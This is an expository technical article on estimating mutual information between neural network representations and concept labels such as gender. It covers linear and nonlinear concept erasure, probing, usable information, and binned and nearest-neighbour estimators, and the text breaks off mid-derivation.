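# Estimating mutual information between neural representations and concept labels

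## Mutual information between a representation and a concept label

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Researchers use it to measure how much information a neural network's internal activations carry about a human concept, such as the gender of the person a text describes or the part of speech of a word. This is especially important after an *erasure*, an edit meant to remove the concept from the activations and leave everything else unchanged. Mutual information is the natural measure to report then because it covers every possible way of reading the concept off the activations, including ways nobody has tried. It is hard to estimate from a finite sample, and how hard depends greatly on whether the aim is to show that information remains or that it is gone.

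### Gender in the vectors of a sentence encoder

Bias in Bios, a common test case, is a collection of web biographies, each labeled with a binary gender and one of 28 occupations. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, passed 399,423 of these biographies through the language model BERT. For each biography, they kept the final layer's output at the marker that opens the text, a vector of 768 numbers. This vector is a *representation*, X, the list of d numbers that a network computes for an input at a given layer (here d = 768). Gender is the *concept label*, Z, a discrete variable with K classes (here K = 2).

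To test whether X carries information about Z, researchers usually train a *probe*, a classifier that predicts Z from X. Saillenfest and Lemberger's probe, a small neural network, predicted gender correctly 99.4% of the time, compared with 53.5% for a guess that ignores the vector. They then learned an erasure, a projection onto 50 dimensions that makes the vectors of the two genders as hard to tell apart as possible. A new probe trained on the erased vectors, X', was correct 54.1% of the time.

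The same experiments give a reason for caution about any probe score, including the one that suggests gender has gone. A rival erasure method, FaRM, did worse on accuracy, leaving the probe at 58.8%. Saillenfest and Lemberger also measured description length, which is roughly the effort a probe needs to reach its performance. A higher figure suggests better erasure, and here FaRM did better, with 236.9 kilobits against 193.5. Both scores depend on a particular probe and how it learns, so they need not agree. Mutual information does not depend on a probe. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) describes it as the theoretical limit on what any observer, however skilled, could extract about one variable from another.

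### Entropy, conditional entropy and mutual information

The definition starts from the *label entropy*, the uncertainty about Z before anyone sees X:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) ln p(z), summed over the K classes.

The unit is the nat with the natural logarithm and the bit with the base-2 logarithm. An evenly split binary label has an entropy of 1 bit, or ln 2 = 0.693 nats. If 53.5% is the share of the larger gender in the biographies, the gender label has an entropy of 0.691 nats, very close to that of an even split.

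Seeing a particular vector x changes the class probabilities from p(z) to p(z|x), and these new probabilities have an entropy of their own. Its average over all vectors is the *conditional entropy*, H(Z|X), the uncertainty that is left on average once X is in view. Mutual information is the difference:

I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X).

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proposed formally defining probing as estimating the mutual information I(X;Z). On their account, a researcher who trains a probe is estimating this quantity even if the write-up doesn't mention it.

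A toy case makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose the representation can take only two values, a and b, with these joint probabilities:

| | female | male | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = a | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| X = b | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The label splits evenly, so H(Z) = 0.693 nats. When X = a, the chances are 2/3 female and 1/3 male, with an entropy of 0.637 nats. When X = b, they are 1/4 and 3/4, with an entropy of 0.562 nats. The value a turns up 60% of the time and b 40%, so

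H(Z|X) = 0.6 × 0.637 + 0.4 × 0.562 = 0.607 nats (0.875 bits),

I(X;Z) = 0.693 − 0.607 = 0.086 nats (0.125 bits).

The best guess here is "female" on seeing a and "male" on seeing b, which is right 70% of the time. Accuracy and information are measured on different scales, so although 70% looks well above chance, the representation removes only about an eighth of the uncertainty about the label.

### The same number as a distance between classes

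By Bayes's rule, the ratio p(z|x)/p(z) equals p(x|z)/p(x). Mutual information is the average logarithm of the first ratio, so it is also the average logarithm of the second, and grouping that average by class gives

I(X;Z) = Σ p(z) D( p(x|z) ‖ p(x) ).

Here p(x|z) is the distribution of representations within one class, and p(x) is the distribution of representations pooled across all classes. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(p/q) under p, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The right-hand side is a Jensen–Shannon divergence weighted by class frequency, a standard measure of how much several distributions differ. Ross (2014), in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*, uses the equality between mutual information and this divergence to turn an estimator of one into an estimator of the other.

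This method gives the same answer for the toy table. X takes the values a and b with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 among females, 0.4 and 0.6 among males, and 0.6 and 0.4 in the pool. The divergence from the pool is 0.0915 nats for females and 0.0811 nats for males, and the average is 0.0863 nats.

This form makes erasure easier to think about because it turns a question about the label into one about how much the distributions of vectors differ between classes. As Ross points out, mutual information responds to any such difference, whether in means, variances or higher moments. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved that equal class means are enough for linear erasure, the condition in which no linear classifier beats a constant guess. But classes with equal means can still have very different distributions.

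### Properties

Mutual information is never negative, because it is an average of divergences that are never negative. It is zero exactly when every class has the same distribution of X, that is, when X and Z are independent.

There is also a ceiling. The entropy of a discrete label cannot fall below zero, so H(Z|X) is at least zero, and

I(X;Z) ≤ H(Z) ≤ ln K.

The mutual information is at most 0.693 nats for gender and 3.33 nats (4.81 bits) for the 28 occupations. This limit does not depend on the dimension of X, so a vector of 768 or 10,000 numbers can carry at most one bit about a binary label. The mutual information reaches H(Z) only when the class distributions do not overlap, so that each vector determines its label.

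The *data-processing inequality* concerns what happens when someone transforms X. If X' depends on X alone, apart perhaps from independent random noise, then

I(X';Z) ≤ I(X;Z).

By the data processing inequality, processing a representation without access to the label can lose information about the label but can't add any. An eraser that had access to the true label might write it into the output, and the inequality would then fail. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) requires the eraser to work without the label, partly so that it can be used on unlabeled inputs.

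When the transformation is invertible, the inequality applies in both directions, from X to X' and back, so I(X';Z) = I(X;Z). Rotating the vectors, rescaling them or passing them through an invertible neural network therefore leaves the mutual information unchanged. In the toy table, a function of X can either rename a and b, which preserves the 0.086 nats, or merge them, which reduces the mutual information to zero. Other measures of dependence lack this invariance. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) contrasts mutual information with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a popular measure whose value depends on the choice of kernel, the function that scores how similar two vectors are.

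Saillenfest and Lemberger object that the erasure method FaRM and a related method, KRaM, learn invertible functions that become only nearly non-invertible by the end of training. Because mutual information is invariant under invertible maps, such functions strictly speaking remove no information, however low the probe's accuracy falls.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current chatbots, almost surely give distinct hidden states to distinct prompts. The hidden state therefore carries exactly as much information about any label as the prompt does. Pimentel and colleagues had reached the same conclusion for BERT, assuming that no two of its contextual vectors are identical and ignoring the limited precision of computer arithmetic. If the text determines the label, then I(X;Z) equals H(Z), whether or not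 a realistic probe could find the label.

Pimentel and colleagues concluded from this that the field needs a separate account of how *easy* information is to extract. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* gives one for an observer with limited data. The data-processing inequality no longer holds in that setting, because rearranging the data can help an observer who has little of it. Belrose and colleagues work with *usable information*, the reduction in uncertainty that a restricted family of probes can achieve, which is a lower bound on I(X;Z). Both approaches are reasonable for studying what a network does with its representations, but a guarantee that a concept cannot be recovered must hold even for an observer with unlimited skill.

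### Perfect erasure

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* gives the promise its exact form. An erasure that turns X into X' is perfect if

I(X';Z) = 0.

By the divergence formula, the mutual information is zero exactly when the erased vectors have the same distribution in every class. Saillenfest (2026), in *MUtE*, constructs an eraser to meet this condition. It applies a separate map to each class and sends every class to the same target distribution. Each map is invertible, but the eraser as a whole is not, because it sends a vector from a female biography and its male counterpart to the same point.

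The definition does not require X' to keep any information about X, so a map that sends every input to the same vector satisfies it. Researchers therefore also require X' to keep as much information about X as possible, and Simai and colleagues put both requirements in a single definition. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* shows that, for representations with finitely many possible values, a perfect eraser can keep at most I(X';X) = H(X|Z), which equals H(X) − I(X;Z). Perfect erasure thus loses at least the information that X held about the label, which is at most one bit for gender. Whether an eraser can lose only that much depends on the data.

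A claim about I(X';Z) depends on what distribution X is assumed to have. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* treats X as a variable with finitely many values, because a vocabulary is finite. *MUtE* assumes smooth densities, obtained in principle by blurring the individual vectors. The two assumptions can give different results for the same eraser. If an eraser maps each vector in a finite list to a different output, it is invertible on that list and has erased nothing, even if the blurred classes would overlap completely.

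### Estimates, lower bounds and upper bounds

For real vectors, p(x|z) is unknown, so any reported value of I(X';Z) is computed from samples. The value may be a *point estimate*, which is meant to be close to the true value but can be above or below it, a *lower bound*, which is at most the true value, or an *upper bound*, which is at least the true value. A bound computed from samples holds only with some stated probability, such as 95%, and is called a *high-confidence bound*.

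Probes supply lower bounds. The *cross-entropy* of a probe is the average negative log-probability that it gives to the true label on held-out data. Pimentel and colleagues show that its expected value equals H(Z|X) plus a penalty, the average divergence between the true class probabilities and the probe's. The penalty cannot be negative, so

H(Z) − (cross-entropy of the probe) ≤ I(X;Z).

On the same toy table, a probe that always makes the best guess and gives it probability 0.7 has a cross-entropy of 0.611 nats. The resulting lower bound is 0.082 nats, just under the true mutual information of 0.086. If the probe makes the same guesses with probability 0.95, its cross-entropy rises to 0.935 nats and the bound drops to −0.241. That bound is still correct, but it is useless because mutual information is never negative.

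A lower bound from a single good probe can show that information remains after erasure. If a probe on erased vectors gives a high-confidence lower bound of 0.2 nats, at least 0.2 nats remain and the erasure is incomplete. A lower bound near zero does not show that the erasure succeeded, because a weak probe can give the same result when information remains. Showing that little remains requires an upper bound well below the label entropy H(Z), such as 0.02 nats, which would limit what any probe could extract. H(Z) is always a valid upper bound, but it is too loose to help here, and samples alone cannot provide a much tighter one without assumptions about the distribution.

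Point estimates support neither claim unless something is known about their errors. Pimentel and colleagues had this problem when they compared how much information BERT's vectors and context-free word vectors carry about parts of speech. Under their assumptions, BERT's vector determines the word, so by the data-processing inequality it must carry at least as much information as the context-free vector. But the estimate for BERT was higher in only five of eleven languages. Each estimate was a lower bound from a separate probe with its own error, so the difference between two estimates is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true difference.

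Published claims of erasure mostly rest on evidence of the first kind. Simai and colleagues train their eraser to drive HSIC to zero, which with a suitable kernel happens only under independence. They reduce a probe's accuracy on BERT vectors to about 56% for gender while keeping it at about 74% for occupation, but note that training on a finite sample need not reach the ideal conditions of their theorem. Saillenfest reports that MUtE reduces probe accuracy to that of always guessing the most common class. But MUtE must predict each vector's class to choose a map, and according to Saillenfest's analysis, wrong predictions remove any guarantee that the class distributions end up equal. The probes' near-chance scores do not give an upper bound on the information that those errors leave behind.

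## Why linear erasure leaves mutual information almost unchanged

Unlike most erasure methods, linear erasure has a proven guarantee, but the guarantee covers only linear probes. A representation can meet it and still keep most of its information about the label.

### What LEACE guarantees

A linear probe scores each class with a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates plus a constant, then turns the scores into probabilities. Belrose and colleagues call their exact version of linear erasure *linear guardedness*. Vectors are linearly guarded if, for every loss that is convex in the scores, including cross-entropy, no linear probe has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction. A logistic regression trained on such vectors therefore can't do better than predicting the class frequencies for every vector.

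Their main theorem shows that linear guardedness is equivalent to each of two simpler conditions:

- every class has the same mean vector;
- every coordinate of X' has zero covariance with every class indicator, a variable that is 1 for members of the class and 0 for everyone else.

The two conditions amount to the same thing because the covariance of coordinate i with the indicator of class j is

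Cov(X'ᵢ, Zⱼ) = p(Z = j) · (E[X'ᵢ | Z = j] − E[X'ᵢ]).

If all classes have the same mean vector, a linear probe can do no better than a constant prediction. This follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Within each class, the probe's average loss is therefore at least the loss at its average score, which for a linear probe is the score of the class's mean vector. Equal means make this score the same for every class, so predicting it for every input does at least as well as the probe. If the means differ, a linear probe can achieve a lower cross-entropy than any constant prediction by putting a small weight on the direction in which they differ.

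LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, meets the condition with the smallest mean squared change to the vectors that any affine map can achieve. Its formula is

X' = X − W⁺PW(X − E[X]).

The matrix W rescales the vectors so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. P projects the rescaled vectors onto the directions in which they covary with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. LEACE then subtracts the result from the original vectors.

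There are at most K − 1 such directions. The K class indicators add up to 1, so their covariances with any coordinate add up to zero, and the last covariance follows from the rest. LEACE therefore removes one dimension for gender, and Belrose and colleagues report that it removed 17 for a set of 18 part-of-speech tags in BERT. INLP, an older method that repeatedly trains a linear probe and projects out the directions the probe used, removed 360 dimensions for the same tags, and a probe still scored above majority-class accuracy afterward. Removing so few dimensions with LEACE does little damage to other information, but for gender it leaves 767 of BERT's 768 dimensions, which might still encode gender.

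### Two classes with equal means

A simple example shows how much mutual information can remain. Suppose that after erasure there are two equally likely classes of 768-dimensional vectors, both Gaussian with mean zero. The covariance matrix is I for the first class and 1.2 I for the second. The means are equal, so X' linearly guards Z.

The two densities differ only through the squared length of the vector, ‖x‖². It averages 768 in the first class, with a standard deviation of 39, and 921.6 in the second, with a standard deviation of 47. The two ranges barely overlap. Given x, the log-odds of the second class are

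ln [p(second | x) / p(first | x)] = ‖x‖²/12 − 384 ln 1.2 = ‖x‖²/12 − 70.01.

The best possible classifier therefore chooses the second class whenever ‖x‖² exceeds 840.1. The figures that follow are a direct calculation from the chi-squared distribution, not a published result. This classifier mislabels 3.6% of the first class and 3.8% of the second, which gives a *Bayes error*, the error rate of the best possible classifier, of 3.7%. The average entropy of the class probabilities given x is 0.096 nats, so

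I(X';Z) = 0.693 − 0.096 = 0.597 nats (0.86 bits).

The vector still contains about 86% of the label entropy. The classifier's guess alone contains 0.535 nats of information about the label, which is less than the vector's 0.597 nats, as the data-processing inequality requires.

Each coordinate carries only about 0.002 nats of information about the label. The classes separate only because their variances differ slightly, and in the same direction, across all 768 coordinates. A probe that uses coordinates one at a time, or weighted sums of them, misses this pattern.

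The guarantee also doesn't cover the accuracy of linear classifiers, because accuracy is not a convex loss. In this example, a linear rule that chooses the second class whenever the first coordinate exceeds 1.05 is right 51.1% of the time, slightly better than chance. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes a similar gap for AUROC, the probability that a random member of one class scores higher than a random member of the other. Equal class means don't force the AUROC of every linear score to be 0.5, although the symmetry of the Gaussians does in this example.

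### Nonlinear probes on linearly erased vectors

Real representations behave much like the example. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, tested 13 language models with between 0.5 and 27 billion parameters. From the middle layer of each they tried to erase three concepts: gender in Bias in Bios, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in a set of written evaluations, and safety in a collection of rated chatbot responses. Each test used 12,000 examples, of which 2,400 were held out. After applying LEACE they trained a new probe, a small neural network with 128 hidden units. They then repeated the test after also projecting out the two directions in which the class covariances differed most. The accuracies, averaged over the 13 models, were:

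| Concept | Always guessing the majority class | Probe after LEACE | Probe after LEACE and the covariance projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% |
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% |
| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% |

In the last column, removing two covariance directions lowered the probe's accuracy on sycophancy almost to the majority rate. Nearly all the remaining information this probe could detect was therefore a difference in variances, as in the equal-mean example. For gender and safety, a good deal of information remained even after this removal.

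Probe accuracy after LEACE varied widely around the averages. The probe still predicted gender with 88.9% accuracy in Llama-3.2-3B and sycophancy with 92.0% in Mistral-7B. In five of the 39 combinations of model and concept, accuracy fell to the majority rate. One of those five, gender in Gemma-3-12B, is a false success. Accuracy was 53.9% after LEACE, exactly the majority rate, but 60.6% after the further projection. A projection can't add information about gender, so the information was still there after LEACE and the probe had failed to detect it. The other four may be genuine successes.

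Nonlinear probes recovered less after erasure from image representations. Avitan and colleagues erased 40 facial attributes from the vectors that the image model CLIP computes for celebrity photographs. After LEACE, a nonlinear probe's accuracy averaged 6.4 percentage points above the majority rate and was within half a point of it for 16 attributes. Each test held out only 300 images, so it could easily miss small amounts of remaining information.

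Belrose and colleagues had left open whether a network trained with an eraser inside it would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a case where this happens. The experiment used LEACE to erase information about an image's background at layer 9 of DINOv2, an image model, while the model's weights could still change. At that layer, a refitted linear probe had an AUROC of 0.59, close to chance, but a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. The class means matched, but the class covariances had different orientations. Within two more layers, linear probes could detect the background again, because a ReLU layer can compute products of its inputs, which turns a difference in covariance back into a difference in means.

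Simai et al. and others respond to such leaks with erasers designed to make X' and Z fully independent. A more theoretical argument suggests that a linear eraser usually removes no information.

### The injectivity argument

Texts are finite strings over a finite vocabulary, so the set of possible texts is countable, and it is finite if texts have a maximum length. A network that computes a representation vector deterministically from the text can therefore produce only countably many vectors, even though each vector consists of real numbers.

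The next premise is that different texts get different vectors. It isn't obvious, because many parts of a transformer, such as normalization, send different inputs to the same output. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* proves it for decoder-only models in three steps:

1. The final vector is a real-analytic function of the network's parameters, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. For two given prompts, the squared distance between their vectors is then real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero.
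2. It isn't zero everywhere, because one can write down parameters that give the two prompts different vectors. Parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore give them the same vector with probability zero.
3. A step of gradient descent is itself a real-analytic map that doesn't squash a region of parameters with positive volume into a set of measure zero, so training doesn't create collisions either.

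The theorem requires smooth activation functions, such as GELU, and a finite number of training steps of size below 1. It fails if someone deliberately gives two vocabulary items the same embedding, and it doesn't cover BERT. When the premise holds, X contains all the information about Z that is in the text.

What remains is the projection. LEACE maps two vectors to the same point only if their difference lies in the subspace it removes. For a binary concept that subspace is a single line, the line through the difference between the two class means. A countable set of vectors has only countably many differences, and so only countably many dangerous lines among a continuum of possible ones. Unless the difference between the class means happens to run exactly parallel to the difference between two particular texts' vectors, LEACE merges nothing. The map is then invertible on the vectors that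 can occur, and

I(X';Z) = I(X;Z).

This argument implies that linear erasure removes no mutual information, but there can be exceptions because the removed line is not random. Suppose that every vector were the sum of a part independent of gender and, for one of the genders, a fixed shift. Subtracting the shift from a vector that has it would give a vector that the other gender could equally have produced. LEACE would then merge each such pair of vectors, and I(X';Z) would be zero. Nonlinear probes still score highly after LEACE in the *MANCE* experiments, which shows that most of the representations there don't have this form.

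### Finite precision and noise

The same argument applies to a projection onto a single random direction, which leaves one real number per text. That number almost surely differs from text to text, so in theory it still carries all the information about gender in its later decimal places. But computers don't store those places, and a 16-bit number has at most 65,536 possible values, so in practice this projection would lose almost everything about a large collection of texts.

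LEACE is different because it leaves hundreds of numbers. At 16 bits each, 768 numbers can hold 12,288 bits, while a prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 needs only about 300. The capacity is enough to give every such prompt its own representation, but the network may not use it that way. A proof about sets of measure zero doesn't apply to a finite grid of numbers, so whether rounding gives two texts the same representation has to be tested.

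*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* reports such tests on six models. Among the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, no two were within 0.000001 of each other. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 after the last. Rounding the network's weights to 8 or 4 bits produced no collisions and increased the smallest distances. An algorithm also recovered every token of 100 prompts from GPT-2 Small's hidden states at all positions. These experiments used unedited vectors, so they are more direct evidence that X identifies the text than that X' does.

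Noise makes a bigger difference than rounding because its effect depends on how far apart the vectors are, not just on whether any of them collide. The recovery algorithm tolerates errors of up to half the distance between the closest competing vectors, but Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so the noisy versions of any two vectors overlap to some degree. As an extreme example, suppose one class always has the vector (1, 0), and the other has (−1, 0.001) or (−1, −0.001) with equal chance. LEACE removes the first coordinate, but the second still determines the class, so the mutual information stays at 0.693 nats. Now add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to both coordinates. The classes are still almost perfectly separable before erasure, but less than a billionth of a nat of mutual information remains after it.

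The equal-mean example retains more of its information under noise because that information is spread over the whole vector. Adding independent noise of variance 1, equal to the first class's variance, to every coordinate changes the covariances to 2 I and 2.2 I. By the same kind of calculation as before, the Bayes error rises to 17.5% and the mutual information drops to 0.31 nats, about half its original value.

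So the injectivity argument is strongest for a network that computes its vectors exactly, and weakens as soon as an observer sees them with noise. It also doesn't show how hard the information is to read. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) treats a model as invertible only if someone can find the inverse in practice, not merely if one exists.

### Whether mutual information is the wrong measure

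If mutual information stays at its maximum after almost any edit, it can't be used to distinguish a good erasure from a useless one. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in cipher. In principle the messages reveal the opponent's plans, so their mutual information with the plans is high, but nobody without the key can use it. Belrose and colleagues note that a neural network could in the worst case hide a concept cryptographically in its representations. They conjecture that no eraser could feasibly stop every nonlinear observer from recovering the concept without damaging the vectors, unless the eraser had detailed knowledge of how the data arose.

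Xu and colleagues propose measuring only what a specified observer can use. They start with a family V of probes, such as all linear ones, that includes the option of ignoring the input. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest expected cross-entropy that the family can reach:

H_V(Z|X) = inf over f in V of E[−ln f(Z|X)].

H_V(Z) is the same quantity for probes that don't see X, and the usable information is

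I_V(X→Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z|X).

I_V equals the ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible probe, but I_V(X'→Z) is exactly zero after linear erasure if V contains only linear probes. Belrose and colleagues proved that the best linear probe after erasure is a constant, and the best constant prediction, the class frequencies, has a cross-entropy of H(Z).

In the equal-mean example, the usable information is 0 nats for linear probes. A logistic regression on the squared length ‖x‖² recovers the full 0.597 nats, because the true log-odds are a linear function of ‖x‖². A figure for usable information therefore means little unless the probe family is stated.

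Its great advantage is that samples can bound it from both sides. If the log-probabilities of all probes in V lie between −B and B, Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the estimate from N samples differs from I_V by at most

4R + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/N),

where R, the Rademacher complexity of the family, measures how well its probes could fit random noise. This gives a high-confidence upper bound on usable information, which samples alone can't give for I(X;Z). It can demand a lot of data, though. With B = 5 and 95% confidence, the second term alone needs about 1.8 million samples to fall to 0.02 nats.

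Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase with processing, which violates the data-processing inequality. This is its main drawback for erasure, which needs a guarantee that holds under any later processing, although Xu and colleagues regard it as a virtue because deciphering a message makes its content more usable. In the DINOv2 experiment, usable information for linear probes was close to zero at layer 9 and came back within two layers, so a value of zero for linear probes doesn't show that the rest of the network can't use the concept. Usable information can also change under an invertible map of the vectors, and it isn't symmetric, since Z may be easy to predict from X when X is hard to predict from Z.

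The objection therefore holds for studies of what a network can readily extract, but not for a guarantee that nobody can recover a person's gender. A restricted family can still support a narrower guarantee if it includes every method a realistic observer might try.

### Information in a subspace

Guerner, Svete and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, object to I(X';Z) = 0 for a different reason, which is that it can require an eraser to remove features that merely correlate with the concept. Their example is a language with two verbs, in which "go" appears only in the singular and "walk" only in the plural, and the singular occurs 70% of the time. One axis of the representation encodes grammatical number and the other encodes the verb. Erasing the number axis seems like the right edit, but the mutual information stays at its maximum of 0.88 bits (0.61 nats) because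 the verb still determines the number. Reducing it to zero would require erasing the verb axis too, which would leave nothing in the representation.

Their alternative is a *counterfactual* mutual information. It splits each vector into a part inside the supposed concept subspace and a part outside it, then recombines the two parts as though they were independent. The language model's next-word probabilities for these recombined vectors determine the concept labels, so the method doesn't need a separate probe. An erasure succeeds if, under this artificial distribution, the part outside the subspace has close to zero mutual information with the label. In the two-verb example, the mutual information is exactly zero, because the recombined vectors include "walks" and "go", and the verb no longer predicts the number.

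Guerner and colleagues applied this to grammatical number in English verbs and found that the one-dimensional subspace from LEACE contained roughly half of the concept information. So one linear direction doesn't account for everything the model encodes about number, even by a standard that disregards correlations between the two parts.

The counterfactual measure is useful for studying which part of a representation a model uses to generate words. But it describes vectors that mostly never occur, and Guerner and colleagues acknowledge that the independence it assumes probably never holds for a real concept. Someone who obtains the erased vectors of real sentences can still infer grammatical number from the verb. A claim about how much that person could learn must therefore bound the ordinary I(X';Z), which includes information from correlated features.

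## Estimates by binning and by nearest neighbours

I(X;Z) is defined in terms of the class probabilities at each vector x. A sample rarely contains the same vector twice, so these probabilities can't be estimated separately at each vector. Two older families of point estimates therefore pool nearby vectors. Binning groups them into cells, while nearest-neighbor methods use a ball around each vector that is smaller where the data are denser.

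### Counting labels in cells

To bin a representation, a researcher cuts the space of vectors into cells and counts the members of each class in each cell. The cell B is then a discrete variable, and the estimate is

Î = Σ (n(b,z)/N) ln [N n(b,z) / (n(b) n(z))].

Here n(b,z) is the number of vectors in cell b with label z, n(b) and n(z) are the totals for cell b and label z, and N is the sample size. The calculation is the same as for the toy table of two values and two genders, except that observed frequencies replace the true probabilities.

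The cell B is a function of the vector X, so by the data-processing inequality the exact I(B;Z) is at most I(X;Z), and coarse cells lose information. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger explain in *Estimating Mutual Information* that the estimate converges to the true value if the sample size first goes to infinity and the cell size then goes to zero. With a fixed sample, shrinking the cells creates an upward error.

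That error comes from the counts. To first order, an entropy computed from counts over M occupied cells is too low by (M − 1)/(2N) on average. Mutual information equals H(B) + H(Z) − H(B,Z), and if every class can occur in every cell, the three entropies cover M, K and MK possible values. Their errors combine to

bias ≈ [(MK − 1) − (M − 1) − (K − 1)]/(2N) = (M − 1)(K − 1)/(2N).

Suppose that 2,000 vectors fall into 200 cells and that gender is independent of the cell. The true mutual information is zero, but the estimate averages 199/4,000, or about 0.05 nats, with a standard deviation of about 0.005. Someone who didn't know about the bias would conclude that an erasure had left 0.05 nats of information about gender in the vectors. If the label is one of 28 occupations instead, the bias is 27 times as large for the same number of vectors, so keeping it at 0.05 nats requires 54,000 vectors.

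Subtracting the bias works reasonably well when each cell holds many vectors. Kraskov and colleagues warn that this first correction is often not enough, and that the full series of corrections diverges for any finite sample.

### When every vector has its own cell

If the cells are so small that no two vectors share one, each occupied cell contains a single label. The estimated uncertainty about the label given the cell is then zero, so the estimate equals H(Z) whatever the true mutual information is. Shuffling the labels at random would leave the estimate unchanged, even though it would destroy all the information. The first-order formula also fails here, because for an evenly split binary label it gives a bias of about 0.5 nats, while the actual error for independent labels is 0.693 nats.

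High-dimensional vectors reach this limit even with coarse bins. Cutting each of 768 coordinates into just two intervals creates 2⁷⁶⁸ cells, or about 10²³¹. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, saw the effect in a much smaller network that classified images of handwritten digits. With two intervals per neuron, the entropy of the cells was about 9.21 nats, or ln 10,000, in every hidden layer throughout training, so nearly every one of the 10,000 images had its own cell. A binned estimate of a layer's information about any label of those images would have been close to the label's full entropy.

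If every coordinate in the equal-mean example is cut at zero, the cell records only the signs. By symmetry, every pattern of signs is equally likely in each class, so I(B;Z) is exactly zero, although the vector carries 0.597 nats. But any sample of realistic size puts each vector in its own cell, so the estimate is 0.693 nats.

Better cells would solve the problem in this example. Splitting the vectors into two cells at a squared length ‖x‖² of 840.1 retains 0.535 of the 0.597 nats, and with 10,000 vectors the bias is only 0.00005. This works because the true distributions are known and differ only in length. For a real representation, we don't know in advance which summary of the vector to bin. A binned estimate with few, well-filled cells can therefore show that information remains after an erasure, but a low value may only mean that the cells were poorly chosen.

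### The dispute over compression

Binned estimates were central to a dispute about how neural networks learn. The dispute concerned the information a hidden layer carries about the network's input, not about a concept label, but the estimates have the same problem in both cases.

In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) trained small networks, with layers narrowing from 12 neurons to 2, to sort 4,096 input patterns into two classes. They divided the output range of each tanh neuron, −1 to 1, into 30 equal intervals and calculated how much information each layer carried about the input during training. They reported a short phase in which the network fitted the labels, followed by a long one in which the information about the input fell. They believed that this "compression" largely explained the absence of overfitting in deep learning.

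Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the curves for tanh. When they trained the same network with ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, the ReLU layers showed no compression. They studied a single neuron with a Gaussian input and traced the difference to the shape of the function. As the neuron's weight grows, tanh pushes almost all outputs close to −1 or 1, into the two outermost intervals, and the binned information falls toward 1 bit. But tanh is invertible, so the output still determines the input exactly. Because the input is continuous, the true mutual information is infinite at every stage, and any finite estimate depends on the choice of intervals. They got similar results with a nearest-neighbor estimator, because a better estimator doesn't help when the true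 value is infinite.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used a finite set of 4,096 inputs, so the true mutual information is finite but still uninformative. Goldfeld and colleagues point out that such a network maps each input to a different vector for almost any weights, so the information is ln 4,096, or 8.3 nats, throughout training. The rises and falls in the published curves therefore had to be estimation errors. When Goldfeld and colleagues made the intervals smaller, the curves moved toward 8.3 nats.

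The errors reflected how tightly the vectors clustered. In a deterministic network, the binned information about the input is the entropy of the cells, which is high when the vectors spread over many cells and low when they gather in a few. To check that clustering was the cause, Goldfeld and colleagues added Gaussian noise inside the network, so that the information was no longer constant and they could estimate it with a proven error bound. The information fell when vectors of the same class clustered together, and the entropy of the cells followed the same trend. Constraining the weights to prevent tight clusters also removed the compression, and test accuracy was 98% with the constraint and 97% without it. Compression therefore didn't seem necessary for good performance.

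In *Information Bottleneck* (2021), Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen reran both earlier experiments with 30, 100 and 256 intervals. Their results supported or contradicted the compression claim depending on how they binned.

An erasure can produce the same false effect. Dividing every vector by ten is invertible, so it removes no information. But with cells of fixed width, the shrunken vectors fall into fewer cells, classes that were in separate cells now share one, and the binned estimate of information about the label drops.

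### Entropy from nearest neighbors

Nearest-neighbor estimators use distances between points instead of fixed cells. The basic version, which Kozachenko and Leonenko published in 1987, estimates the entropy of a continuous variable from the distance between each point and its k-th nearest neighbor. The density is high where that distance is small.

The calculation uses the digamma function ψ, which plays the part of a logarithm corrected for small counts. For whole numbers,

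ψ(n) = −0.577 + 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1),

with ψ(1) = −0.577, and for large n it is close to ln n. Take one of N points and draw a ball around it that just reaches its k-th neighbor. The logarithm of the probability inside the ball has an expected value of exactly ψ(k) − ψ(N), whatever the distribution and the dimension. If the density is roughly constant inside the ball, that probability is also the density times the ball's volume. Solving for the log density and averaging over all points gives

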